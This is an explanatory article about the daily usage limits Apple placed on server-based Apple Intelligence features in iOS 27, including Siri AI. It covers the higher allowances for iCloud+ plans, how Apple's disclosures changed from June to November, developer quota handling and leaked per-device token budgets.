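# Apple Intelligence usage limits in iOS 27 and the higher limits for iCloud+ subscribers

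## Apple Intelligence, its server models and iCloud+

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the artificial intelligence features of its iPhone, iPad, Mac and other systems. It can rewrite an email, summarize missed messages, edit a photo or generate a picture, and it powers Siri, the company's assistant. Apple introduced it in 2024 and includes it in the price of supported devices. Many of its features run on the device itself. Others need models too large for a phone or laptop, so they run on servers. When Apple announced iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, it also announced daily usage limits for some of these server-based features. Subscribers to most plans of iCloud+, the company's paid storage service, get higher limits. The higher limits begin with version 27.3, according to Apple support text that Hackett (2026) quoted in November in *Limits Coming to Apple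 Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*.

### Siri AI and iOS 27

Apple previewed iOS 27 on June 8, 2026, at WWDC, its annual developer conference, and released it on September 14. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported the date from Apple's iPhone event the week before, and Apple's newsroom lists both the software updates and Siri AI under that date. The matching systems for iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset are also numbered 27. Apple calls the whole set "the 2027 releases", although they came out in 2026.

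The largest change was Siri AI, a rebuilt, conversational version of the assistant. According to Apple's June announcement (Apple, 2026), it can search a person's messages, emails and photos for details such as a hotel confirmation number or a restaurant a friend recommended. It can also answer questions from the web, respond to what is on the screen, carry out actions inside apps, and draft and edit text almost anywhere the user types. People can ask follow-up questions, and a separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices.

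*The New Siri AI*, a review based on use during the summer's beta period, found Siri AI good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday questions. Its main weakness was in taking action. Siri AI can do only what an app's developer has set up in advance, and it cannot operate the screen by itself, as AI agents such as Claude and Codex can on a Mac. The praise is more relevant to daily limits than the complaint, because people will send far more requests to an assistant that answers everyday questions well than to one they trust only with timers.

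Siri AI launched as a beta in English, and Apple added more languages on October 26. In June, Apple said Siri AI would initially be unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union and on all devices in China. iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11 Pro Max, which Apple used in its speed tests, but Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) lists the iPhone 15 Pro as the oldest phone that supports Apple Intelligence, along with iPads and Macs that have an M1 chip or later. The usage limits don't affect people who install iOS 27 on older phones, because those phones lack the features the limits apply to.

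### The models and Google's part in them

Apple Intelligence relies mainly on five models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which Apple describes in a technical overview. Two run on the device, and three run on Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple built for AI requests too demanding for a device.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | General on-device model with 3 billion parameters |
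| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer, more powerful devices | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | General server model, designed for speed and efficiency |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Generating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses tools |

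Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. A device has to hold the ones in use in its working memory, which keeps large models off phones. AFM 3 Core Advanced partly avoids this limit by keeping its 20 billion parameters in the device's flash storage and loading only 1 to 4 billion of them for a given request. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every word, so the model selects the ones it needs when it processes the prompt and changes the selection only occasionally. It still requires at least 12 GB of memory on iPads and Macs.

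In Apple's own tests, the server models are considerably better than their predecessors. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer to the 2025 server model's on 64.7 percent of text prompts, and the older model's on 8.7 percent. AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by roughly another 10 percent on text and 14 percent on understanding images. Apple compared its on-device and cloud models with their predecessors but not with each other, so these figures don't show how much worse an answer from the phone would be.

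Google helped make all five models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement, with the next Apple Foundation Models "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). When Apple announced the new features in June, it described the models more loosely as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models" (Apple, 2026). Neither description gives much technical detail. Engadget reported that Apple used Gemini in training the models behind Siri AI. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more specifically that Apple distilled its models from Gemini models, which means training them to reproduce the output of larger ones.

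Apple's technical overview does not mention distillation. It describes a common starting point for all the models and Apple's own designs for several of them. AFM 3 Cloud extends an architecture from 2025, and AFM 3 Core Advanced builds on a technique that Apple researchers developed. The overview gives no architecture for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most powerful model. It is most likely that Apple used Gemini in developing its models, and that a question to Siri AI goes to one of those models and not to Google's Gemini service.

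Google's other role is hosting. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud, the first time Apple has placed Private Cloud Compute in another company's data centers. NVIDIA has confirmed the arrangement, and so have two Google engineers in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Press accounts of "Gemini-powered Siri" tend to conflate Google's two roles, though Google could have either one without the other.

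### What happens to a request

Apple Intelligence does some tasks on the device and sends others to a server. Apple explained in the December 2025 edition of its privacy page that a model on the device analyzes each task to see whether the device can complete it. The September 14, 2026 edition no longer describes that step, but it lists notification ranking as an example of a task that stays on the device and image generation as one that goes to a server. Siri AI does some work on the device even when a request goes to a server, because the index it searches for a person's messages and files is on the device.

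The rest of the process follows a design that Apple's security engineers published in 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute*. The device puts together a request consisting of the prompt, the model to use and some settings. A load balancer, the machine that spreads work across a data center, sends the device a list of a few servers that are likely to be free. The device checks that those servers have valid certificates and run software that Apple has listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it. A relay operated by an outside company hides the device's internet address. Instead of a name or account, the request carries a single-use credential that proves it is legitimate without revealing who sent it. One of the servers decrypts the prompt, runs the image model, returns the picture and deletes the data.

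Apple keeps a little information about the exchange: the approximate size of the request and the response, which feature was used and how long the job took. It says it cannot link this information to an Apple account. To see which requests left the device, users can turn on a log in the privacy settings, under "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report".

Requests to Google's data centers follow the same rules on different hardware. Apple's security team wrote in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that Apple keeps complete control of the software there, that its devices will trust only software Apple has approved, and that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) showed a permission prompt that appears before certain features, such as generating shapes in Apple's office apps, send anything to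 Google Cloud.

The two paths also differ in who pays for the computing. When a model on the phone ranks notifications, it uses the owner's chip and battery. Apple has paid to develop the model, but further uses add nothing to its costs. A request to Private Cloud Compute occupies a server until the model has answered, and somebody has to buy or rent that server and power it. An extra request in the middle of the night adds very little to the bill because the servers are already there. The main expense is having enough servers for the busiest hours, and it grows as people use the features more. This is consistent with Apple's support page about the limits, which lists the complexity of a request and the demand on the system among the things that can change how much a person may use.

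### iCloud+ and Apple One

Before iOS 27, iCloud+ had no role in Apple Intelligence. iCloud is the online storage where Apple devices keep backups, photos and files, and every account comes with 5 GB free. iCloud+ is the paid version, with plans of 50 GB, 200 GB, 2 TB, 6 TB and 12 TB. Subscribers also get HomeKit Secure Video, which stores encrypted recordings from compatible home security cameras, and privacy features such as Hide My Email, which creates throwaway addresses that forward to the user's real one. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026) describes iCloud+ as something people bought to stop storage warnings on their iPhones, which suggests that they seldom subscribed for these extras.

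Camera recording, though, already depended on the size of a customer's storage plan. The 50 GB plan covers one camera, the 200 GB plan five, and the larger plans any number. iOS 27 extends this practice to the higher Apple Intelligence usage limits and to a new Home app feature that uses Apple Intelligence to describe what happened in a recording. The feature covers one camera on the 2 TB plan, two on the 6 TB plan and five on the 12 TB plan.

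Many people get iCloud+ through Apple One, which bundles it with Apple's music, television and games subscriptions. Its three versions include 50 GB, 200 GB and 2 TB of storage. In June, MacRumors inferred in *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) from the words "most iCloud+ subscription plans" that the cheapest plan might not qualify for the higher limits, while Apple One subscribers probably would. These guesses are hard to reconcile, because the smallest Apple One bundle includes the same 50 GB as the cheapest plan.

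### Limits before iOS 27

Apple's own models seem to have had no visible usage limit before iOS 27, though the evidence comes from customers. In January 2026, FilipOfficial (2026) wrote on Apple's support forum, in *Does Apple Intelligence & Private Cloud Compute have usage amount limits?*, that they had used Private Cloud Compute to summarize long texts more times a day than they could count and had never been stopped. In the top-ranked reply, another user, relying partly on an internet search, wrote that Apple's models generally had no limits. Neither post rules out a hidden threshold against abuse, but such heavy use would have reached a limit of any ordinary size.

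FilipOfficial also wondered whether privacy was the reason, since Apple might be unable to track how much any one person used its servers. The design does not necessarily prevent this, because a company can limit how many single-use credentials it issues to a device without learning which requests the device uses them for.

A better explanation for the change is that more of the work has moved to servers. When Apple introduced Image Playground in 2024, the app made pictures on the device, and Apple advertised that people could therefore make as many as they liked. The iOS 27 version produces photorealistic images with a new model on Private Cloud Compute, so each picture now costs Apple money, which it did not before. Image generation was the only feature Apple named when it announced the limits in June.

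iPhone owners had in fact seen a daily limit in their settings before, but it applied to ChatGPT. Since iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, Siri and some other features have been able to pass requests to OpenAI's chatbot through an extension. It is off by default and works without a ChatGPT account, as Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* explains. MacRumors' *iOS 18.2 Beta 2 Shows Siri ChatGPT Limit, Offers 'Plus' Upgrade Option* (2024) found a line in the beta's settings reading "Under Limit", next to an offer to subscribe to ChatGPT Plus for $19.99 a month. Free users got a small number of requests to the best model every 24 hours, and two generated images a day. After that, Siri switched to a cheaper version of ChatGPT and kept answering. The display was not always reliable: the writer of iDownloadBlog's *How to use ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* once saw "Over Limit" on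 a Mac before sending a single request.

The ChatGPT extension remains in iOS 27 and has its own usage limit. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, people who connect an account get whatever their ChatGPT plan provides, so paying Apple for more storage should not change that limit. Siri AI sends a request to ChatGPT only when the user explicitly asks for it. Other requests stay with Apple's models, and Apple's limit applies to those that need a server.

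## What Apple disclosed, and when

On June 8, 2026, the day it announced iOS 27, Apple said that some features would have daily limits and that most iCloud+ plans would raise them. It gave no numbers, did not name the plans, and left unclear whether the limits covered Siri AI. In September it confirmed that they did, and in November it named the plans. It still has not published the size of the free allowance. The offer had been public for more than seven weeks when Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, talked about paid upgrades on a call with investors in July, though people often date the disclosure to that call.

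Apple changed its wording each time it returned to the subject:

| Date | Where | Siri AI named? | On the limits | On getting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Keynote and press releases | No | Some features "have daily usage limits" | "most iCloud+ subscription plans" |
| September 9 | Footnote to an Apple Watch announcement | Yes | Features "are subject to daily usage limits" | "for a fee in the future" |
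| September 9 | Support page | Yes | "In the future, Apple will implement usage limits" | "for a fee" |
| November 16 | Revised support page | Yes | "Apple implements daily usage limits" | "eligible iCloud+ plans, starting with the 27.3 release" |

### June 8: the keynote and the press releases

Apple disclosed the usage limits when it announced the features, though they were easy to miss. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, first mentioned them near the end of the 76-minute presentation that opened WWDC. In the transcript of Apple's *Keynote* (2026), he says that the new features in Apple's apps will be free, then adds that some of them, including image generation, "have daily usage limits because they rely on powerful server models", and that "increased access is available with most iCloud+ subscription plans". Apple printed nearly the same two sentences in the availability notes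 of its main press release that day, and at the end of the notes in its separate release about Apple Intelligence.

Apple's statement left out almost everything a customer would need to plan around the limits. Apple did not say how many images a free user could make, what would happen once the user reached the limit, or when the limits would take effect. It said "most" iCloud+ plans would have higher limits, which excluded at least one of the five plans, but it did not identify which.

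It was also unclear whether the limits applied to Siri AI. Federighi mentioned them after the Siri part of the keynote, as he was wrapping up the part about other apps. The main press release applies them to "some Apple Intelligence features", which could include Siri AI, since Apple describes it as powered by Apple Intelligence. But the notes on Siri AI, further down the same list, don't mention a limit. A customer could reasonably have concluded that the limits applied mainly to pictures.

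The sentence about iCloud+ caused a different misunderstanding. Apple wrote that the plans with increased access "also include Apple Intelligence support for compatible Home cameras", which suggests that the same plans offer both benefits. But higher usage limits start with the 200 GB plan and the camera features start with the 2 TB plan, so four of the five plans offer the first benefit and three offer the second. Both counts qualify as "most" plans, although the 200 GB plan doesn't fit Apple's wording because it lacks the camera features.

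Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a technical presentation at the same conference, described how the arrangement would extend beyond Apple's own apps. Apple offered developers with fewer than 2 million first-time App Store downloads free use of its model on Private Cloud Compute. It said that people using those apps would have access to the cloud model every day, and that "iCloud+ subscribers will have expanded access". Apple dropped the word "most" here, so a developer could have concluded that every paid plan included this expanded access.

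### Where the July date comes from

Reporters noticed the limits immediately. Wccftech's *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google's Gemini* (2026), published at 2:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 8, mentioned the daily restrictions and the additional use included with iCloud+. MacRumors quoted the press release on June 9 and put the higher limits for subscribers in its headline. A week after the keynote, iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?* noted that Federighi had tied the higher limits to iCloud rather than a new subscription. These articles rule out July as the disclosure date.

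The later date may have taken hold because not every June report mentioned the paid option. *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* (Axios, 2026) reported that Apple wasn't charging for the new AI features but would limit daily use because of the load on its servers. It did not mention iCloud+. On July 30, Axios ran the headline *Tim Cook says heavy Siri users may have to pay extra* (2026). Anyone who relied on those two articles would have first learned in July that more use could cost money.

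MacRumors may have added to the confusion by repeating the June statement. On July 2, *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New Perks* listed the higher limits as one of two new benefits. MacRumors guessed that every plan above 50 GB would qualify, and that the camera features would probably need at least 200 GB. A second version, *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New iOS 27 Perks*, followed on July 29. By then Apple had said that the camera features required 2 TB, and MacRumors wrote that it wasn't clear whether the higher limits did as well. Apple had disclosed nothing new about usage limits since June.

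Apple's earnings call of July 30, transcribed in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), is probably the main source of the July date. Michael Ng, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked what Apple had learned from the public beta about computing costs and about recovering some of them through iCloud+. His question suggests that investors already connected iCloud+ with those costs. Tim Cook replied that it was early and that he didn't want to claim "a complete plan". He expected some people to use the new features a lot, so Apple would have "some kind of upgrade possibilities on iCloud Plus" and those people could "buy up the stack".

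Techlicious' *Apple may charge extra for some Siri features* described this as the first time Apple had confirmed on the record that it planned to charge for any part of the new Siri. That description has some basis, since Apple's June statement to customers had named image generation but not Siri, while Cook was answering a question that mentioned Siri AI. But Federighi had already announced the general offer, more AI use for people on most iCloud+ plans, from the stage.

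Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, also said at the time that the plan "isn't new" and had been in place since WWDC, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*. Since June, he had expected Apple to charge for some of Siri's functions. iDrop News quoted his prediction that Siri's older functions would stay free and unlimited, while its conversational and generative features would eventually get limits and then require a fee. After the call, he added that 2 TB plans had higher limits for Siri AI as well as for other Apple Intelligence features. Apple had not confirmed that detail.

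Others thought Cook was hinting at something new. MacRumors' *Apple Plans Paid iCloud+ Upgrades for Heavy AI Users* (2026) suggested that Apple might sell add-ons specifically for AI use. 9to5Mac's *Heavy Siri AI usage could cost more than we expected* raised the possibility that an iCloud+ subscription would only let users buy extra use, without including any. It argued that Cook would have spoken more plainly if a subscription included higher limits.

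That relied heavily on one loose phrase, and Cook was clearer later in the same call. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would force Apple to invest more in equipment. Cook said its effect on costs was uncertain, but that people who used it a lot could "move up on an iCloud plan". This describes an ordinary upgrade from one storage plan to the next. In *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*, Oreskovic (2026) also took the remarks to be about iCloud itself, and reported that AI might bring the service more users.

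### September 9: two texts that disagree

Apple next addressed the limits on September 9, when it introduced the Apple Watch Series 12, five days before it released iOS 27 (Apple, 2026). In a footnote to an announcement about the new watches' health features, which Apple World Today reproduced, Apple wrote that certain features "are subject to daily usage limits". The same day, MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* quoted a support page on which Apple said it would introduce the limits "in the future".

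Both texts named Siri AI, along with photo editing, Image Playground and Apple's cloud models in the Shortcuts app. Apple had now put a limit on Siri AI in writing. This was the important news of the day because such a limit affects far more of what people do with their phones than a limit on generated pictures.

The support page and the footnote are hard to reconcile on timing, since Apple had no reason to promise limits for later if they already applied. The support page is the better guide because it deals specifically with the limits and uses the future tense deliberately. The footnote's present tense is weak evidence that the limits already applied, because Federighi had also said in June that features "have" daily limits, when the software existed only as a test version for developers. Apple had most likely decided to impose limits but had not settled, or would not say, when it would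 enforce them. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) noted the next day that Apple had given no starting date.

The support page was also vaguer about how long a limit lasts. Apple described the limits as daily in the footnote, but on the support page it said only that a feature would become available again "after a time out period", which could mean an hour or a day.

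Apple's September texts were less specific than the June keynote about how customers could get extra use. In June, Apple had said that it would come with iCloud+. In September, it mentioned only "a fee", without giving the amount or saying what the fee would buy. The support page listed individual iCloud+ plans, but only for the camera features. MacRumors and Apple World Today both referred readers back to the June statement. They turned out to be right, although the September texts did not rule out a separate AI subscription.

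The support page's second paragraph opened with "Starting with the 2027 software releases". Apple uses "2027 software releases" to mean the version 27 systems, though a reader in September 2026 could easily have taken it to mean software due the following year. The phrase does not indicate when the limits start.

### November 16: the plans

Apple rewrote the support page on November 16, the day MacRumors reported the second beta of iOS 27.3. In the new version, as Hackett quoted it, Apple replaced the mention of an unspecified fee with "eligible iCloud+ plans" and specified that the higher limits start with iOS 27.3. Apple also added a table of all five plans. The 50 GB plan has the same allowance as a free account, and each larger plan has a higher multiple of that allowance.

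The table settled most of the guesses from the summer. MacRumors was right that the cheapest plan would not qualify. Gurman was right that the 2 TB plan would raise the limit for Siri AI, although the increase begins one plan lower, at 200 GB. 9to5Mac had feared a separate charge, but the table lists none, so people who already pay for 200 GB or more get the higher limits as part of their plan.

Hackett's headline, *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*, is slightly misleading because subscribers have limits too. Their limits are higher, except on the 50 GB plan, which gives no increase. His main complaint was that the table compares the plans without giving the baseline figure. Apple calls the free allowance for Siri AI "generous" but doesn't say how many requests it covers. The only specific numbers in circulation come from beta code, not an Apple announcement.

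The revision also left some doubt about when the limits themselves begin. Apple tied the increased access to the 27.3 release, but its sentence about daily limits is in the present tense and has no date. Someone using iOS 27.2 might therefore already have a limit, with no way to raise it by paying. Apple may instead have been describing rules that would start with 27.3 for everyone.

Apple changed the text at the same address, so links in September articles now lead to the November terms. Those terms omit the promise of limits "in the future" and the reference to a fee, but MacRumors' September report includes both. The terms could change again before they take effect. iOS 27.3 was still in testing at the start of December, when MacRumors listed a third public beta. An October MacRumors headline said Apple Intelligence would reach China in December with iOS 27.3, which suggests a release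 before the end of the year.

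## Which requests count against a limit

In November, Apple listed four categories of features with daily limits: Siri AI, images, the server models in the Shortcuts automation app, and other companies' apps that use Apple's server models. Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes the list from Apple's support page. All four rely on Private Cloud Compute. Requests that a device handles itself don't count, and Apple tells developers they can use the on-device model without limit.

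The list isn't complete. Apple says the limited features "include, but aren't limited to" the ones in these categories, and its usage terms reserve the right to change which features have limits at any time. For example, Apple doesn't list Image Wand, which turns rough sketches in the Notes app into finished pictures, but it does much the same job as Image Playground and may well count too. Camera summaries in the Home app have a different kind of limit, on the number of cameras.

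### Everyday and advanced Siri requests

Apple divides Siri requests into everyday and advanced ones, and people can keep making everyday requests after they reach their limit. "Set a timer for 3 minutes" and "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street" are everyday requests. Asking Siri to text Mark the address of Annika's party and tell him when to leave home to get there on time is an advanced request. Apple's other advanced example is adding a summary of a note about a San Francisco trip to an email draft.

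Both party requests end with one text message to Mark. In the everyday version, the user has supplied the address, so Siri only has to find Mark in the contacts and send the message. In the advanced version, Siri has to work out which party the user means and find its address and starting time, perhaps in an old message or a calendar entry. Then it has to estimate the travel time from home, subtract it from the starting time and write the message. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so if Siri picks the wrong party, Mark gets the wrong address and time.

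The device still does the searching, and Apple (2026) wrote in June that the toolbox Siri AI uses to act in apps also works entirely on the device. Siri most likely needs the server for the reasoning that connects the steps. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Apple built for complex reasoning and tool use, would suit the party request, though Apple doesn't say which model handles it. iMore's *I’d be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who wondered why limits apply when requests can run locally. One answer is that Siri can search for the party on the phone and still need a server to plan the message.

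The trip note is less obvious, because Siri only has to find one note and summarize it. Apple's on-device model can summarize text too, but it can take in much less at once than the server model, so a long note might not fit.

These examples suggest that a request is everyday when the user supplies all the details, and advanced when Siri has to find something in the user's own information or compose something new. Apple hasn't stated a rule, though, and summaries of its examples can mislead. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) lists texting among the simple commands that don't count against the limit, but one of Apple's examples of an advanced request is also a text message. Apple's examples don't cover questions about the web or follow-up questions in a conversation. Drafting probably counts, since Apple puts a note about usage limits under "Write with Siri" on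 its feature page.

These uncertain cases matter more if the allowance is small. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) describes a leaked limit of 20 advanced requests a day for each iPhone without a larger plan.

### Images

The image category covers Image Playground, which makes new pictures, and three editing tools in the Photos app. Clean Up removes an unwanted object, such as a passer-by. Extend continues a photo beyond its original edges. Spatial Reframing lets the user move the viewpoint, change the angle or zoom in, as if the camera had been somewhere else. In Image Playground, the user describes the picture they want and can then change it with another description or by touch.

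In each case the model has to create something the camera didn't record: the wall behind the passer-by, the ground outside the frame, or the side of a chair that faced away from the lens. Apple's server model for images does this by diffusion, which is what the "D" in its name stands for, according to Apfelpatient, a German technology site. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps, so even a small edit takes repeated computation. Cropping or brightening a photo requires none of this and doesn't count against a limit.

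People rarely get the picture they want on the first attempt. Apple doesn't say whether each revision in Image Playground counts as a new request, but it probably does, because each one needs more work from the server.

### Shortcuts and third-party apps

Shortcuts lets people combine actions into automated routines, and one action sends a prompt to an AI model. In the 2025 version, according to MacStories' *I Have Many Questions About Apple’s Updated Foundation Models*, the user could type any prompt and get an answer from Apple's on-device model, its model on Private Cloud Compute, or ChatGPT. MacStories wasn't sure at the time whether Apple would limit use of the Private Cloud Compute model.

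Apple now limits the use of AFM Cloud and the more powerful AFM Cloud Pro, its two server models in Shortcuts. Only some iCloud+ plans include AFM Cloud Pro. A shortcut sends the server a prompt and any attached text, and can use the answer in its next step. Because users choose the model, they can easily save their allowance by giving simple jobs to the on-device one. They can also easily waste it, since a shortcut that asks a server model to summarize every document in a folder of 50 would send 50 prompts after a single tap.

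In the fourth category, the user may not know that Apple's servers are involved. In a WWDC video for developers, Apple (2026) demonstrated this with an app that summarizes articles. The user selects a file and presses a button, the app sends the text and images to Private Cloud Compute, and the server returns a summary.

Developers have good reasons to choose the server model, which can process about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once, compared with about 4,000 for the on-device model, or 8,000 on newer devices. The server model can also reason before it answers, at one of three levels. At the deepest level, the reasoning may be longer than the answer. Apple says that limits may vary with the complexity of a request, so a developer's choice of level could affect how quickly users reach their limits, but Apple hasn't explained how.

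### Near the limit and after it

Apple says it will notify people who reach their Siri AI limit. It doesn't promise to warn them beforehand, although it lets other developers show such a warning in their apps. Once people reach the limit, their advanced requests pause until the allowance resets, which Gizchina says happens at midnight local time, or until they upgrade to an eligible iCloud+ plan.

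In *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, Velasco (2026) expects reaching the limit to be a significant downgrade for people used to talking with Siri, because the assistant will go back to handling only simple requests, much as it did before iOS 27. Free users of the ChatGPT extension still got answers after reaching their limit, but Apple hasn't described a similar fallback to a weaker model for advanced requests. Someone who has run out can still dictate the party message to Mark, but has to look up the address and travel time first.

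Reaching one limit doesn't use up the others. Apple says in its terms that a feature may become unavailable or lose some functions until its limit resets, but people can continue using other features. For example, someone who has reached the daily limit for pictures can still ask Siri to work out when to leave for a party.

It is less clear whether tools in the same category share an allowance. Hackett understood Apple to mean that every feature has its own limit. In September Apple wrote about reaching a limit "in a particular feature", but in November it wrote that it sets limits on "feature categories". The newer wording suggests that using Clean Up could leave less of the allowance for Image Playground.

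### What developers have to handle

Apple lets smaller developers use its servers for free if they stay under the cap on downloads. They must also belong to the App Store Small Business Program, according to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*. Each request counts against the iCloud account of the person using the app.

This gives developers less reason to limit requests than if they were paying for them. An app that sends several requests where one would do costs its developer nothing, but its users reach their limit sooner. Third-party apps are a separate category, so those users should still be able to use Siri AI, but they might not be able to use another app that depends on the same server model.

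When the allowance runs out, the app's request fails with a "quotaLimitReached" error. The app can also check whether the person is below, near or over the limit and, in some cases, when the allowance will reset. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* advises developers to keep a message on the screen, with a button that shows the upgrade options, rather than use an alert, which people can dismiss and forget. In the WWDC video, Apple also suggested disabling the button that sends requests, and warning people when they are close to the limit so they can decide which requests are worth making.

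Apple recommends that apps switch to the on-device model when there is no internet connection. When a user has reached their limit, it recommends showing a message and offering an upgrade. Developers can also switch to the on-device model in that case, and the user might not notice much difference in a short summary.

The warning system has not worked reliably. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer, vocaro, described sending requests from a Mac running a beta of macOS 27 until Apple's system refused them. On August 20, this happened after 786 requests. The developer's program checked the account's status 1,517 times that day, before, during and after the block, and every check showed the account as below the limit and not approaching it.

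The error was also unexpected. The app received "rateLimited", which Apple's documentation describes as the result of too many requests in a short time. But requests were still failing 40 minutes later, and the same Mac had sent requests at a similar or faster pace without trouble. In a later test, vocaro did get the "quotaLimitReached" error, but the status still showed the account as below its limit.

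An Apple engineer replied that a rate-limit error lasting that long was worth investigating. Another Apple employee thought the number of requests was the likely cause, and suggested sending fewer than 200 longer requests or spacing them differently. vocaro explained that the hundreds of short prompts were for testing, so the results are better evidence about Apple's warnings than about how often ordinary users will reach a limit.

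The fault occurred in a public release as well as the beta. On October 16, another developer reached the limit after about 450 requests on the public release macOS 27.0.1, and again the status showed no problem. Requests worked the next morning. That developer's app now ignores the status and switches to the on-device model when it gets the error. This keeps the app working, but its users get no warning before they reach the limit.

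At least some limits were in place before version 27.3. In the October test, Apple was already enforcing a daily limit on at least some third-party requests, a month before it announced that higher limits would start with that version. It may have treated Siri AI differently.

### Excessive and automated use

Apple's terms also include a separate rule that lets the company slow down, restrict or suspend use that is "excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent, illegal or otherwise unreasonable". The rule was in the terms by September 10, when iClarified (2026) reported it.

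The daily limits apply to normal use, and people who reach one can wait for the reset or pay for a larger plan. The rule on unreasonable use has no published threshold or reset time, and the terms make no exception for subscribers. Apple judges whether use is unreasonable by the number, frequency and complexity of requests, the demand on its system and the person's pattern of use.

The word "automated" is unclear because Apple also offers its server models in Shortcuts, an app for automation. Apple presumably means programs that flood its servers, not a shortcut that summarizes someone's calendar every morning. The terms set no threshold between the two, so a shortcut that runs every few minutes could conceivably break the rule even if its owner's plan allows that many requests.

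## How large the free allowance is and how it is counted

Apple has not published the size of the free daily allowance, which it calls the standard device limit, or confirmed any of the reported figures. The best available figure is 20 tokens a day for Siri AI on each device, which a leaker known as pdfu found in the second beta of iOS 27.3. One question can use more than one token, so 20 tokens might cover about ten advanced requests. In early December, several news sites reported that the limit had been 320 tokens until then, which would make the new limit a cut of almost 94 percent.

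### What Apple says

In the support text that Viticci quotes, Apple calls only Siri AI's limit "generous", not the limits for images, Shortcuts or other companies' apps. iMore explains that each device has its own allowance, so someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has three. If the iPhone's allowance runs out, the other two devices should still handle advanced requests.

The allowance resets every day, though Apple doesn't say at what hour. Gizchina reports that it resets at midnight local time, in which case people who run out earlier in the day would wait longer. If Apple instead counted requests over the previous 24 hours, the allowance would return gradually. The developer who hit a limit in October and found requests working the next morning could have been under either system. Apple doesn't mention carrying over unused requests, and daily limits normally don't allow it.

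Apple's limits may also vary with the complexity of a request and the demand on its system, which may be one reason Apple doesn't publish a single figure. Still, Apple describes its paid plans as multiples of the standard device limit, so it must have some definite quantity to multiply.

### The leaked token budgets

The first figures came out on November 27, eleven days after beta 2. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) credited pdfu with finding a base allowance of 20 tokens per device, and *Siri AI usage limits reportedly start at 20 tokens a day* (Chawake, 2026) gave the same number that day. Gizchina listed pdfu's other figures: 10 tokens a day for images, 5 for the cloud model in Shortcuts, and 5 for third-party apps that use Apple's server models. According to pdfu, these separate budgets are active in 16 regions, including the United States, Canada and India.

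The image allowance covers both Image Playground and the generative edits in Photos, so they may well share it. If each version uses one token, a first attempt at a single picture and nine revisions would use up the day's ten tokens.

Five tokens a day is very little for automation. At one token per document, a shortcut that summarizes a folder of 50 documents would take ten days on the free allowance. A shortcut that called the server once an hour would run out of tokens after five hours.

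The budget for third-party apps is just as small. If each request uses one token, an app that sends Apple's server one request per article could summarize five articles a day. In October, one developer sent about 450 requests before reaching a limit, roughly 90 times as many.

Numbers in beta code are good evidence of what Apple was testing in mid-November but weaker evidence of what it will release. A number in the code may be a default that Apple's servers can override, and Apple may have chosen a low one so that testers would reach the limit and try the upgrade screen. pdfu's figures also come from beta 2 of iOS 27.3, and a third public beta was out by the start of December. Apple's usage terms let it change the limits at any time, including after release.

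### Why one request can use several tokens

Each token in the leak covers one request to Private Cloud Compute, however many words the request involves. These tokens are different from the pieces of text, also called tokens, that language models process.

A request can need several trips because Siri AI often works in steps. It plans the task, runs a tool such as a search, and then answers. Gizchina explains that each step can be a separate trip. It repeats pdfu's example of asking Siri to find a bookshop open right now, which uses two tokens.

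The two trips probably work like this. On the first, the server model receives the question and sends back an instruction to search for nearby bookshops and their opening hours. After the search, the device sends the results to the model on the second trip, and the model picks a shop that is open and writes the answer. The second trip is needed because the model doesn't have the opening hours until the search has run.

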